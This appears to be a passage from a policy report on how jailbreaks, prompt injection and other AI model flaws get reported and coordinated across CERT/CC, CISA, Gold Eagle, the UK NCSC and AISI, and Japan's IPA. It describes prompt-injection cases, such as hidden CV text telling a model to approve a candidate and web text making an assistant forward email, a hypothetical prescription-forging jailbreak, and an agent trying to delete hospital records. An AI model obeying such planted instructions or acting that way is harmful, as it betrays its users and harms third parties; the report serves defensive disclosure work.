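By contrast, CERT/CC's November 2026 note on file names in Apple's file system covered an ordinary case involving many vendors. CERT/CC could report that several of them had assigned CVE IDs and issued patches. Not every company cooperated, but readers could at least check the patches.

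If CERT/CC's sentence about altered services is correct, several large companies still changed their products after hearing from it in 2025, which is the main purpose of coordination. That would mean a coordinator can get companies to act on a jailbreak but has much less influence over what they say in public. In CERT/CC's account of Time Bandit, OpenAI had likewise mitigated the flaw, but OpenAI's status was Unknown. These are only two cases, and in both the evidence that the vendors acted comes mainly from CERT/CC.

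### Whether vendors accept such reports

The silence might be less surprising if AI companies did not regard jailbreaks as reportable. The best evidence on this is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which also circulated as *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. The University of Edinburgh researchers took 264 companies from lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for a way to report vulnerabilities to each one on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

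The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers then recorded which types of AI flaw each policy accepts or excludes. The table shows six of these types.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
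| Theft of a model by querying it | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The shares apply only to policies that mention the type, which makes them easy to misread. The 27% for jailbreaks is three policies out of 11. Measured against all 264 companies, about 1% explicitly accept jailbreak reports and 3% explicitly refuse them, and the rest don't mention them. The percentages also rest on so few policies that one company changing its mind would move the jailbreak figure by nine points. (The paper's own summary gives 17% for hallucination, although its counts give 14%.)

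Companies are less likely to accept a report the further its description is from traditional security. They accept a report of one customer reading another's data whether the cause is a model or a database. They are less willing to accept one that describes a technique, such as jailbreaking, or a bad answer.

Several companies gave reasons for excluding AI flaws. Google said in its policy that a jailbreak only affects the user's own session and that preventing it completely may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that such problems are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. Meta excluded issues that nobody can consistently reproduce. Across all types of AI flaw, eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven said the behaviour was expected.

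Google is right about account security, since a jailbreak in the user's own session does not let the attacker into anyone else's conversation, but its argument leaves out the people the attacker then harms with the answer. Meta's point is stronger in practice because a company can't confirm a fix for something it can't reproduce, but finders could largely address this by supplying success rates.

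Piao and colleagues also sorted the companies by their general attitude. Among the 46 they classed as proactive, nine were "active supporters" with detailed rules for AI reports, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI was in a smaller group of companies that exclude AI issues from their reward programmes but offer another way to submit them.

Three of the seven companies in CERT/CC's table had some of the most welcoming policies in the industry, and a fourth had a channel, but CERT/CC lists all four as Unknown, with no statement. The researchers collected policies up to August 2025, a few months after the note, so some may have changed. Bug bounty policies are also mostly written for individuals who want a reward, and say little about how a company will respond when a coordinator asks for its status.

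A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, has no AI rules in its policy but has patched a flaw that let an attacker run commands through a prompt injection.

Piao and colleagues' most useful recommendation for flaws that affect several companies is that makers of products built on someone else's model should either forward reports to the model's developer or tell finders which model they use and where to report. This would have helped with Copilot. The researchers found that about 48% of model providers mention AI flaws or products in their policies, compared with 17% of the other vendors. A finder who reports a flaw to the product's maker will therefore often reach the company less prepared to handle it.

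### What counts as a fix

CERT/CC wrote that vendors had altered their services "to prevent the jailbreak", but did not say what the vendors changed, in which products, or when. The possible changes differ greatly in what they achieve.

The quickest fix is a filter, a separate program that checks the user's text or the chatbot's answer and blocks what it recognises. A company can add one within days without changing the model. But users can phrase the Inception jailbreak in many ways, so a filter that looks for the reported wording will miss a different story with the same structure. A filter on the answers is harder to get round by rewording the question, though it must recognise dangerous content in every form the model can produce. The filter also protects only the product it is attached to. Another company that uses the same model through a programming interface may not have it, and neither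 will anyone who has downloaded a model. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral all publish the weights of some of their models, and later changes to their websites don't affect downloaded copies.

In further training, the developer writes or generates examples in which the chatbot follows its rules inside a fictional scenario, and adjusts the model's weights until it does so more often. The new behaviour can extend to wordings that were not in the examples, and it reaches everyone who moves to the new version. The training can also go too far, so that the chatbot refuses to write a crime novel.

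In 2022 Lohn and Hoffman gave four reasons why a vendor might knowingly leave a machine-learning flaw in place: no complete fix exists, retraining costs too much, the safer model performs worse, or protection against one attack increases exposure to another. They illustrated the cost with GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. OpenAI found a bug in its training but decided it was not serious enough to justify spending an estimated $4.6 million on retraining. Lohn and Hoffman illustrated the loss of performance with a competition to make image classifiers more robust. The winning entry's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 62%, and attackers could still fool it more than half the time.

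Cost is now a weaker reason not to fix a jailbreak, because developers routinely adjust a finished model with a relatively small amount of extra training, and operators of online chatbots often release new versions. Cisco's results from July 2026 suggest there is still no complete fix. A vendor can stop a particular jailbreak, perhaps quickly, but probably can't prevent new ones.

Lohn and Hoffman compared such systems to software that its maker no longer supports, such as Windows XP, whose remaining users carry the risk. They expected responsibility to shift from vendors to users and their security teams. This works for a hospital that chooses to keep an old computer, but it works badly for jailbreaks because the chatbot's user is the attacker. The only users who can take on the responsibility are companies that build chatbots into their own products. These companies can limit what the chatbot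 can access or add their own filters.

Outsiders had almost no way to check whatever changes the vendors made in 2025. Testing all 15 combinations of jailbreak and chatbot 59 times each, enough to rule out a 5% success rate, would take 885 conversations. Even if every attempt failed, the test would show only that the original wording had stopped working on that day. Vendors could make checking easier by publishing how often a range of similar prompts succeeded before and after the change. CERT/CC could ask for those figures in the statement section of its vendor entry, but the companies that sent no statement seem unlikely to volunteer them.

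### Low severity and systemic weakness

CERT/CC described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own" but warned that their systemic nature heightens the risk. Both points have some merit.

The jailbreaks give the attacker no access to the company's servers or to other people's conversations, and much of what a chatbot might reveal about drugs or phishing is available elsewhere. But the "low" severity rating was the analysts' judgement, not the result of a published calculation. Under CVSS, a jailbreak that alters some of the chatbot's behaviour scores Low only if the analyst also rates the attack as complex, and an attack that works on eight products with nearly the same text does not look very complex.

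The warning about systemic weakness is best understood as a point about how long the problem lasts. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one chatbot that will provide them, so every company has to fix the flaw before the attacker runs out of options. Suppose each of the eight companies has an 80% chance of fixing it within a month, independently of the others. The chance that all eight have done so is

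$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

which leaves an 83% chance that at least one chatbot still works for the attacker. Even if each company has a 95% chance, there is a 34% chance that at least one has not fixed it. When a flaw affects a single product, customers can also switch to a competitor, but switching would not have helped here.

On the other hand, a second chatbot that gives the same answer adds little to what the attacker already has. A larger number of affected products raises the chance that a jailbreak remains available, but it doesn't make each use more harmful. That harm depends on what the most capable unfixed model knows, which can increase over time even if the jailbreak stays the same. A "low" rating from April 2025 should therefore not be applied to the models of late 2026. Officials have also become more worried. In November 2026, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror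 attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted Senator Maggie Hassan's view that someone will eventually use AI to carry out a major attack unless Congress acts.

CERT/CC added that an attacker can use a legitimate chatbot as a kind of proxy to hide malicious activity. A company that monitors its network might notice an employee visiting a malware forum, but a visit to ChatGPT looks like ordinary work. However, the chatbot's operator, the company best placed to stop the attack, can keep a record of the whole conversation.

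### Later notes with several AI vendors

Among the later AI notes in CERT/CC's lists, only the November 2025 note on Retell AI's voice agents clearly involves several competing companies. CERT/CC gave Retell 87 days' notice and four competitors 61 or 62 days, more than any company had for the two jailbreaks. None of the five sent a statement, despite the longer notice.

In the jailbreak note, CERT/CC named Microsoft's product as affected but gave the company no entry in the table. In the voice-agent note it did the reverse, giving entries to the four competitors although the description covers only Retell's service. Readers might wonder whether those four companies have the same flaw or whether CERT/CC was asking them to check.

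None of the 2026 notes counted by class earlier concerns a jailbreak, although CERT/CC was still handling cases with many vendors. In October 2025 it published a note on several password managers, and in June 2026 it published one on startup programs that let attackers bypass Secure Boot, which checks that a computer loads only trusted software when it starts.

Finders may be reporting jailbreaks directly to the developers, or CERT/CC may have decided that a note listing six vendors as "Unknown" was not worth repeating. FLARE-AI could bring in more cases of this kind, although the developers would still be free not to answer.

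## What CISA says about where AI flaws should be reported

CISA has published guidance on AI security since 2023, and its basic position has hardly changed. It regards AI as a kind of software and says developers should handle AI flaws through their existing software procedures. CISA is fairly clear about how this applies to bugs in the programs around a model. It has said much less about flaws in a model's behaviour, so someone who finds a jailbreak has to work out from several documents where to report it.

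### AI as ordinary software

*Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, by Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring, set out this position in August 2023. Lai was CISA's AI security lead, and Spring was a senior technical adviser at the agency. Spring had already studied difficult cases as lead author of the SEI's 2020 paper on CVE IDs for machine learning and co-author of VU#425163, CERT/CC's note on fooling classifiers.

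In 2023, Lai and Spring advised AI developers to adopt standard software practices for managing vulnerabilities and incidents, and to start using identifiers "like" CVE IDs. Spring's 2020 paper had been much more hesitant, and several of its authors had opposed a CVE ID for gradient descent. The two positions are compatible if the 2023 advice was mainly about the software around models. Just before recommending identifiers, Lai and Spring gave the example of model files that can run untrusted code, the kind of flaw that CERT/CC described in Keras eight months later. They did not say whether AI developers should join the CVE system or build a similar one.

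The post has no instructions for a person who finds a flaw, and it doesn't mention jailbreaks. It discusses adversarial examples, such as inputs that make a car misbehave or hide an object from a security camera. Lai and Spring conceded that these are "practically different" from ordinary failures to check input, even if similar in concept. They did not explain how a vendor should handle a report of an adversarial example.

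They also argued that flaws specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker can change a model's output by breaking into the computer it runs on, and attackers already know how to exploit unpatched software. This is good advice for a company that runs a classifier on a neglected server. It applies less well to a public chatbot, because typing a jailbreak is far easier than breaking into the developer's servers, and the person typing doesn't need to affect anyone else's conversations.

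Their most specific advice on a model flaw concerned attacks that extract training data. They suggested restricting access to a model as tightly as access to its training data. A hospital could do this by keeping a model trained on patient records inside the hospital, but a company can't do the same with a chatbot it sells to the public.

### A promised test of the disclosure process

CISA (2023) went further that November, in a roadmap covering its AI work for 2023 and 2024. It wanted software makers, researchers and others to understand how "AI-specific vulnerabilities" fit into the existing disclosure process. To that end it promised three things:

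- an operational test that would take an AI vulnerability through coordinated disclosure
- entries for suitable AI vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database
- guidance on testing AI systems for security, especially open-source ones

CISA did not explicitly say that the second promise would require a CVE ID for each AI vulnerability, even though the CVE Program's rules did not settle which model flaws should get one.

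The roadmap defines adversarial machine learning broadly, as attacks that make a system behave in ways its owner or operator did not intend. Jailbreaks fit that definition, though the roadmap doesn't mention them. CISA also adopted the definition of AI red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) from President Biden's executive order on AI, which counts harmful or discriminatory outputs among the flaws a tester might find. CISA's definitions in 2023 were therefore broad enough to include flaws in model behaviour, but it gave no instructions for reporting them.

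It is unclear whether CISA carried out the test as planned. It intended to measure progress by how far organisations followed its guidance, which would not show whether any AI vulnerability had gone through the process. CERT/CC's vulnerability notes, which CISA sponsors, come closest to a public test. The Keras note of April 2024 showed that a bug in AI software could go through the usual coordination process even when the vendor disputed it. The first jailbreak note followed in January 2025, after the roadmap's period had ended.

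CISA has since marked the roadmap as archived. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025.

### One framework for testing

In November 2024 Spring, by then CISA's deputy chief AI officer, returned to the subject in *AI Red Teaming*, written with Divjot Singh Bawa, a strategic adviser at the agency. They argued that AI evaluation belongs within the established methods for testing and validating software, which are more than forty years old, and responded to three common arguments for treating AI separately.

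Spring and Bawa argue that ordinary software, like AI systems, can endanger people as well as data, and has done so for decades. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software errors led to several deaths in the 1980s. Testers must also check whether an AI system works reliably in unfamiliar conditions, as the makers of automatic braking systems already have to do for wet roads and unexpected pedestrians.

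The third reason is randomness. Spring and Bawa pointed out that some ordinary bugs are also hard to reproduce. The Therac-25 had a race condition, an error that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order. A jailbreak can likewise be a proper flaw even if it works only some of the time. Analysts who have dealt with race conditions already know that twenty failed attempts don't disprove a report.

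The comparison is weaker for repair. Spring and Bawa acknowledged that finding the lines of code responsible for a race condition can be challenging, but those lines exist and a programmer can change them. A developer trying to remove a jailbreak has no equivalent lines to find. They also cited Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a particular behaviour. Programmers can still prove that a particular program is safe, and they do this for some small, critical programs. Developers have no comparable proof that a large chatbot will always refuse a request.

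In a footnote, Spring and Bawa used definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that show why jailbreaks are awkward for a security agency, although they did not write about jailbreaks or where to report a flaw. NIST defines security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts meant to harm a system, and safety as not leading, under defined conditions, to danger for people, property or the environment. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon is acting intentionally and without permission, as in a security breach, but the danger is to people outside the system, as in a safety failure. Spring and Bawa wanted testers to pay particular attention to security problems that an attacker could exploit to cause safety problems, and this kind of jailbreak is arguably one.

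### The 2025 playbook

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (14 January 2025) has more practical instructions. It comes from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with companies and other agencies. CISA recommends its web form for reporting a cyber incident or a vulnerability in a product or service, partly because the connection is encrypted. Members who use the form should also email their contact at the collaborative. CISA then triages and analyses the information, and may share it more widely or publish it.

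This advice suits a company that finds someone attacking its AI service. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak has no contact at the collaborative and still has to decide whether the jailbreak is an incident or a vulnerability. It is not an incident if nobody has used it to do harm. "A vulnerability in a product or service" fits better, since a chatbot is a service, but the researcher would have to be confident that getting past its refusals counts as a vulnerability.

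### Gold Eagle and flaws found with AI

The "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that the US government set up in 2026 is for software vulnerabilities, not reports of flaws in AI models, though its name could suggest otherwise. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Cyber Director. According to the official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the clearinghouse would coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities", confirm the ones it found, and help distribute patches.

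The White House (2026) announced the result, Gold Eagle, in July and said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. The announcement covers the use of advanced AI to find and repair flaws in the country's software and networks, and does not mention jailbreaks or other flaws in the models themselves.

Some later descriptions are more ambiguous. Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders*, written for public transit agencies, describes Gold Eagle as a way to report and track "AI-related vulnerabilities". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same phrase about the planned clearinghouse. Readers of either could expect a channel for reporting flaws in chatbots. But the sources closest to the programme consistently describe vulnerabilities that AI has found. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold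 Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* quotes CISA's own release, which refers to "AI-discovered vulnerabilities". Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, used nearly the same words at the launch, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

CISA added Gold Eagle to its own disclosure work in August. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes it as software that takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, or presumably in VINCE-NT since CISA launched it in September.

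Suppose an AI tool scans thousands of open-source projects and finds that Tarn's image library never checks a length value. Gold Eagle is meant for this kind of report. A similar bug in SGLang, a program for running language models, would also qualify, because SGLang is software and its maintainers can patch it. Now suppose the same tool finds a passage of text that makes a chatbot explain how to forge a prescription. AI found this flaw too, but there is no code to scan for it and no patch to distribute. Someone could still argue that the order covers it if "software" includes models, as Lai and Spring maintained, but the programme's stated purpose makes that reading unlikely. Gold Eagle would also be worse at removing duplicates, since two prompts for the same jailbreak may share little wording.

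In a different section on AI models, the order directs the NSA, CISA and other agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how capable models are at cyber operations. Developers may also let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats this framework as separate from the clearinghouse. The framework measures what a model could do to other people's computers, and a jailbreak is relevant because it can unlock those abilities for someone the developer meant to refuse. The Congressional Research Service thinks early access could help agencies spot vulnerabilities or routes to abuse before release. However, the arrangement is between developers and the government, and it doesn't give outsiders who find a jailbreak anywhere to report it.

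### The July 2026 guide on disclosure

On 15 July, CISA, the NSA and the Japanese, Dutch and British teams published their joint guide for companies setting up a disclosure programme. It never mentions AI, which is surprising because it appeared a day after the Gold Eagle announcement and six weeks after an executive order devoted to AI. The NSA (2026) came closest to mentioning it in a press release, where it called for disclosure practices to adapt to "emerging challenges and technologies".

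The guide still applies to AI companies, since it is for software manufacturers and online service providers. In a footnote, CISA and its partners define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration. This is narrower than CERT/CC's definition, which requires only that someone can violate a security policy. A jailbreak might meet both definitions if a model counts as software, but the guide's definition leaves out the model if "software" means only code. The guide also refers companies to the CVE Program's rules for deciding whether a report deserves a CVE ID, and those rules include CERT/CC's wording. A company could therefore reach different answers about whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, depending on whether it uses the footnote or the CVE rules.

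Several of the guide's recommendations are hard to apply to a chatbot:

| Recommendation | Bug in Tarn's library | Jailbreak on an online chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers should exploit a flaw only as much as they need to confirm it | One crash is enough | One success confirms it, but the vendor also needs a success rate |
| The vendor should assess the risk to the product and its end users | An attacker can run commands on a user's machine | The victim is often someone who has never used the chatbot |
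| The researcher should have a chance to test the fix | The student opens the malformed file in version 3.3 | Ruling out a 5% success rate takes 59 failed attempts |
| The advisory should give versions, root cause and CVE ID | Version 3.2, a missing length check, one CVE ID | Version and cause are often unknown, and there may be no CVE ID |

The wording on risk may be the most important obstacle. A vendor that followed it literally could conclude that a jailbreak for forging prescriptions poses little risk, because the chatbot keeps working, the user gets what they asked for, and the pharmacy that accepts the forged prescription is neither the product nor its user.

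CISA and its partners also list activities that a company might forbid, including repeatedly accessing a system and making brute-force attacks. They probably had break-ins in mind, but a chatbot company that copied the list into its policy could use it against a researcher who opened dozens of conversations to measure how often an attack works. The guide's sample safe harbour, a promise to researchers, covers legal action but doesn't stop a company from suspending a researcher's account, which is a more likely problem for someone testing a chatbot.

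Other parts of the guide would improve how companies handle jailbreaks. It advises against silent fixes, in which a company repairs a flaw without mentioning it in its release notes. If companies had followed that advice after the Inception jailbreak, customers would have known which chatbots had changed. The guide also advises against requiring researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements, and recommends acknowledging a report within a set time, such as two or three business days. Companies can follow all of this advice without knowing a flaw's root cause.

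### For and against the ordinary channels

CISA's approach lets finders report a flaw without diagnosing it first. If a hidden sentence on a web page makes an assistant forward a user's email, an outsider may not know whether the fault lies in the model, the assistant or the company's settings. With separate channels for software and model flaws, the finder might choose the wrong one. With a single channel, coordinators can sort the reports after they arrive. Spring and Bawa's warning about the drawbacks of parallel processes was about testing, but it applies equally to reporting.

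The staff who run the existing channels also know how to reach vendors, keep an embargo and deal with companies that deny the flaws reported to them. A new AI centre would need years to acquire that experience. Most of CERT/CC's AI-related notes concern infrastructure bugs, to which these skills apply. A separate centre for model flaws might receive few reports, and the existing teams would still need to understand AI software. Security teams already use CVE IDs, which gives them a similar advantage over any new identifier.

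The main argument against relying on these channels is that some harmful flaws are outside their purpose. A recruitment tool that ranks women lower may break the law, but CISA's guidance gives the applicant no reason to think a vulnerability report would help. Someone who finds a jailbreak might also conclude that reporting it would not help, and post it on social media instead. CISA does little to correct that impression, since it describes its work as coordination of "cybersecurity vulnerabilities in software and hardware" and lists industrial controls, medical devices and other familiar technology as examples.

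The channels also depend on a fix being available. Gold Eagle distributes patches, and CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities accepts only flaws with a clear remedy. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US immigration agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies lack clear legal protection when they voluntarily report vulnerabilities to the government. A company that reports a model flaw it can't repair therefore takes a risk for little benefit. According to the article, companies might hesitate most when a flaw has no fix, as is the case with many flaws in trained models.

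The Therac-25 example fits CISA's position less well than Spring and Bawa suggested. Dangerous medical software was never handled through vulnerability reports alone. The Food and Drug Administration approves medical devices before sale, and it has updated that process since the accidents. No agency approves chatbots in the same way, and Executive Order 14409 states that its section on advanced models does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance. The government can still intervene. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But that decision was about the model's abilities, and an outside finder can't start such an intervention by filing a report.

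The arguments for ordinary channels are therefore stronger for receiving reports and contacting vendors than for judging severity, tracking a fix and deciding when a case is finished. CISA could keep one place to report flaws and still write separate instructions for those later steps, much as it already accepts that medical devices and office software need different handling. A smaller change would be to add jailbreaks to its examples of what finders may report, because its documents leave open whether they qualify.

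### What the finder of a jailbreak can do now

Suppose a researcher finds that the prescription jailbreak works on chatbots from three companies. Under the July guide, the researcher would first look for each company's disclosure policy. A sensible place to check is security.txt, a small text file in which the guide recommends that companies publish contact details on their websites. If a policy excludes jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty, the researcher may have to use another channel, such as the form for harmful content.

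If the companies don't reply, or if they disagree about the flaw, the researcher can ask CISA to coordinate. There is a good argument for doing so, because CISA says third-party coordinators like itself are particularly well placed to handle cases with several parties. The guide gives an email address, but the report would now have to go through VINCE-NT. Gold Eagle would probably be the wrong place to report the jailbreak, even if an AI tool had found it.

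The researcher should describe the jailbreak as a vulnerability in an online service and name the usage rule that it defeats. Otherwise a triage analyst might treat the report as a complaint about content. Including the number of attempts and successes on each chatbot would also help, although CISA asks only for basics in its guide, such as a summary or a proof of concept.

CERT/CC is probably the better first place to report this flaw, because it has already published notes on jailbreaks. If a US federal civilian agency runs the chatbot, the first place to report would be the agency itself, because a CISA directive requires such agencies to publish their own disclosure policies.

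The researcher should also agree on a publication date early. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, but the July guide sets no standard period and leaves researchers and suppliers to negotiate the date. Without an agreed date, the slowest of the three companies could hold up the others.

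## How national response teams outside the United States handle AI flaws

The Japanese, Dutch and British teams that signed the July 2026 guide with CISA each follow their own national rules, and a finder in Japan or the Netherlands may contact the national team before considering CERT/CC. Britain has published detailed advice on jailbreaks, but mainly for the companies that run chatbots. China has set up state databases for AI flaws. Japan and the European Union mostly apply rules written for programs and websites, and how those rules apply to trained models is debatable.

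### Britain's advice on safeguard bypasses

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the public-facing arm of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. On 2 September 2025, it and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, published *From bugs to bypasses*, a blog post on how far cyber security approaches can reduce the risks of generative AI. Kate S, who leads the NCSC's AI security research, wrote it with Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI.

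They call the problem a "safeguard bypass". *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes their account of safeguards, which include training a model to refuse, making it unlearn dangerous material, and running separate classifiers alongside it. Attackers get past these by jailbreaking the model, hijacking an agent, or planting a prompt injection in something the model will read. The term avoids the dispute over the word "vulnerability", so a company that rejects CVE IDs for models can still accept that someone has got past its safeguards, and can set up a way to receive reports.

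According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Kate S and Kirk welcomed the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched. They recommended that programmes define their scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success, and that developers review their own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders. They also recommended making reports easy to track and reproduce, with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing conversations.

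An identifier helps the developer find the conversation in its logs, but does less for an outside coordinator, who can't open them.

Kate S and Kirk also warned that sorting and managing reports could be a large burden, and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, reports that developers should first have mature security management and an established way of handling disclosures, since otherwise they might mishandle reported bypasses. The NCSC's starting point was its *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, which advises any organisation to begin with something as simple as a dedicated email address or web form. Many of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined had no such reporting channel.

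The post ended with research questions, including how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model is deployed, and whether organisations could work together on attacks that transfer between models. The lack of deployment information is also why CERT/CC stopped publishing CVSS scores. CERT/CC had tried coordinating a response to transferable attacks four months earlier, with Inception and Liddle's jailbreak. The British bodies still regarded the coordinator's part as unsolved in September 2025. Eleven months later, Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, even though the companies can usually fix one once they know of it.

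### Where a British finder can send a report

Under the NCSC's advice, jailbreak reports go to the developer. The NCSC's own disclosure policy covers addresses under ncsc.gov.uk. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *Vulnerability Reporting Service* accepts reports about public-sector systems when the finder has been unable to contact the owner, and tries to reach the owner on the finder's behalf. It would be a sensible place to go if a British council's chatbot revealed residents' addresses and nobody at the council replied, but it isn't meant for jailbreaks in commercial chatbots.

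The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* explicitly treats AI security as part of cyber security, much as CISA does. It covers AI systems, including generative AI, from design to end of life. The code is voluntary, so it can't be legally enforced against a developer that ignores a report about its model.

AISI, which tests models itself, has the best British figures on how common bypasses are. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports its findings from December 2025. Every system AISI had tested could be bypassed in some way, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. This improvement also makes an analyst at a response team less likely to rediscover a jailbreak from a vague report. In May 2026 the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that AISI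 had found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that produced forbidden cyber content for every query tested. The newsletter argued that such findings are coordination problems rather than one vendor's bugs, and that disclosure programmes should decide how to handle reports of them before the volume of reports forces them to.

### The NCSC on prompt injection

The NCSC has been more definite about prompt injection, which it calls a vulnerability. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explained the reasoning in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published on 8 December 2025. NVIDIA had compared prompt injection to SQL injection to argue that the fault lies in the application. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because people who know SQL injection expect that prompt injection can be completely fixed too.

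That fix relies on separating commands from data, which a language model can't do. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Developers can train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions, or they can mark the CV as data. Both make the attack harder, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the CV, so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

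David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that a less privileged attacker tricks into misusing them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but they can't fully fix a language model, so the system's design has to limit what a confused model can do. David C also quotes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text.

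Under this rule, an assistant would lose permission to send the user's email while it was reading a stranger's web page. A hidden sentence on the page could still distort the summary, but it couldn't get the email sent. The drawback is that the user can't ask the assistant to read a page and send the result to a colleague in one step. David C accepts drawbacks of this kind, and adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

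He also warns against blocking known bad phrases, an approach with much the same weakness as MS-Agent's command filter.

A response team that waited for a patch to remove prompt injection would never close the case. It could instead close the case once an analyst has checked that the vendor has reduced the privileges an attacker can gain. David C expects a bad period before the situation improves. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and programmers got better defaults only after a decade of breaches.

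### British plans for AI incidents

On 12 October 2026 the UK government announced work on incidents involving AI agents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are looking at how to respond, because such incidents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers will also consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

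Near-miss reporting might suit model flaws better than vulnerability reporting does. An agent's attempt to delete a hospital's records shows that something is wrong, even if a permission check stops it and no one can name or reproduce the flaw. But the government is emphasizing essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and the details are still open. The announcement also cites more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities found and fixed in government systems, but these are flaws that AI found in other software, which is also what Gold Eagle covers in the United States.

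### Japan's two branches

Japan has the most formal division of labour. The economy ministry, METI, authorises it in a public notice of 2017, and the arrangement itself dates from July 2004. IPA's *Reporting Status of Vulnerability-related Information about Software Products and Websites* (2026) explains how it works. IPA, a government-backed agency, receives all reports and confirms their content, if necessary with help from AIST, a national research institute. What happens next depends on the type of flaw:

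- For a flaw in a software product, IPA passes the report to JPCERT/CC, which contacts the vendors, works with coordinators abroad and sets the date of the announcement.
- For a flaw in a website that serves the public, IPA notifies the site's manager directly and asks for a correction.

IPA describes software products as operating systems, browsers, servers, software embedded in hardware "and so on". It does not mention AI models, so its report leaves unclear whether a flaw in a model's behaviour is in scope. Bugs in programs such as SGLang clearly count as product flaws. A jailbreak on an online chatbot could be treated as a website flaw, since the public reaches the chatbot through a website. The operator would then hear about it, but JPCERT/CC would have no obvious reason to contact other companies whose chatbots have the same weakness. A model that people download would fit better under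 products. The rule works well for Tarn's library and for a badly written web shop, but it would put two copies of the same model in different categories depending on how people use them.

Between April and June 2026 IPA received 247 reports, 182 about software and 65 about websites. Software reports had almost tripled from 63 in the same quarter of 2025. In the twelve months to June there were 612, up from 276 in the previous twelve months. IPA gives no reason for the increase and no count of reports about AI products. Its breakdown by type of software has no entry for AI, so reports about AI software would be spread across entries such as routers, smartphone apps and web browsers, or fall under "miscellaneous".

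Since 2004 IPA has received 6,716 software reports and declined 637 as outside the ministry's scope. Of the 6,079 it accepted, 53% have led to a public notice and 44% are still being handled. In another 154 cases the vendor decided the reported behaviour was not a vulnerability, and IPA counts these separately. The Keras flaw, which CERT/CC published over Google's objection, and DeepSeek's answer about a "traditional jailbreak" involved similar disagreements. A count based on the vendor's decision could hide many disputes about models.

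Publication is slower than CERT/CC's 45-day default would suggest. The table covers all 3,236 software reports that have reached a public notice.

| Time from first report to public notice | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 45 days | 914 | 28% |
| 46 to 100 days | 700 | 22% |
| 101 to 300 days | 799 | 25% |
| More than 300 days | 823 | 25% |

Half of the reports took more than 100 days. That delay may be reasonable for a router bug if it allows time to prepare a patch. But a chatbot's operator might replace the model several times in that period, so the notice would describe a system that no longer exists.

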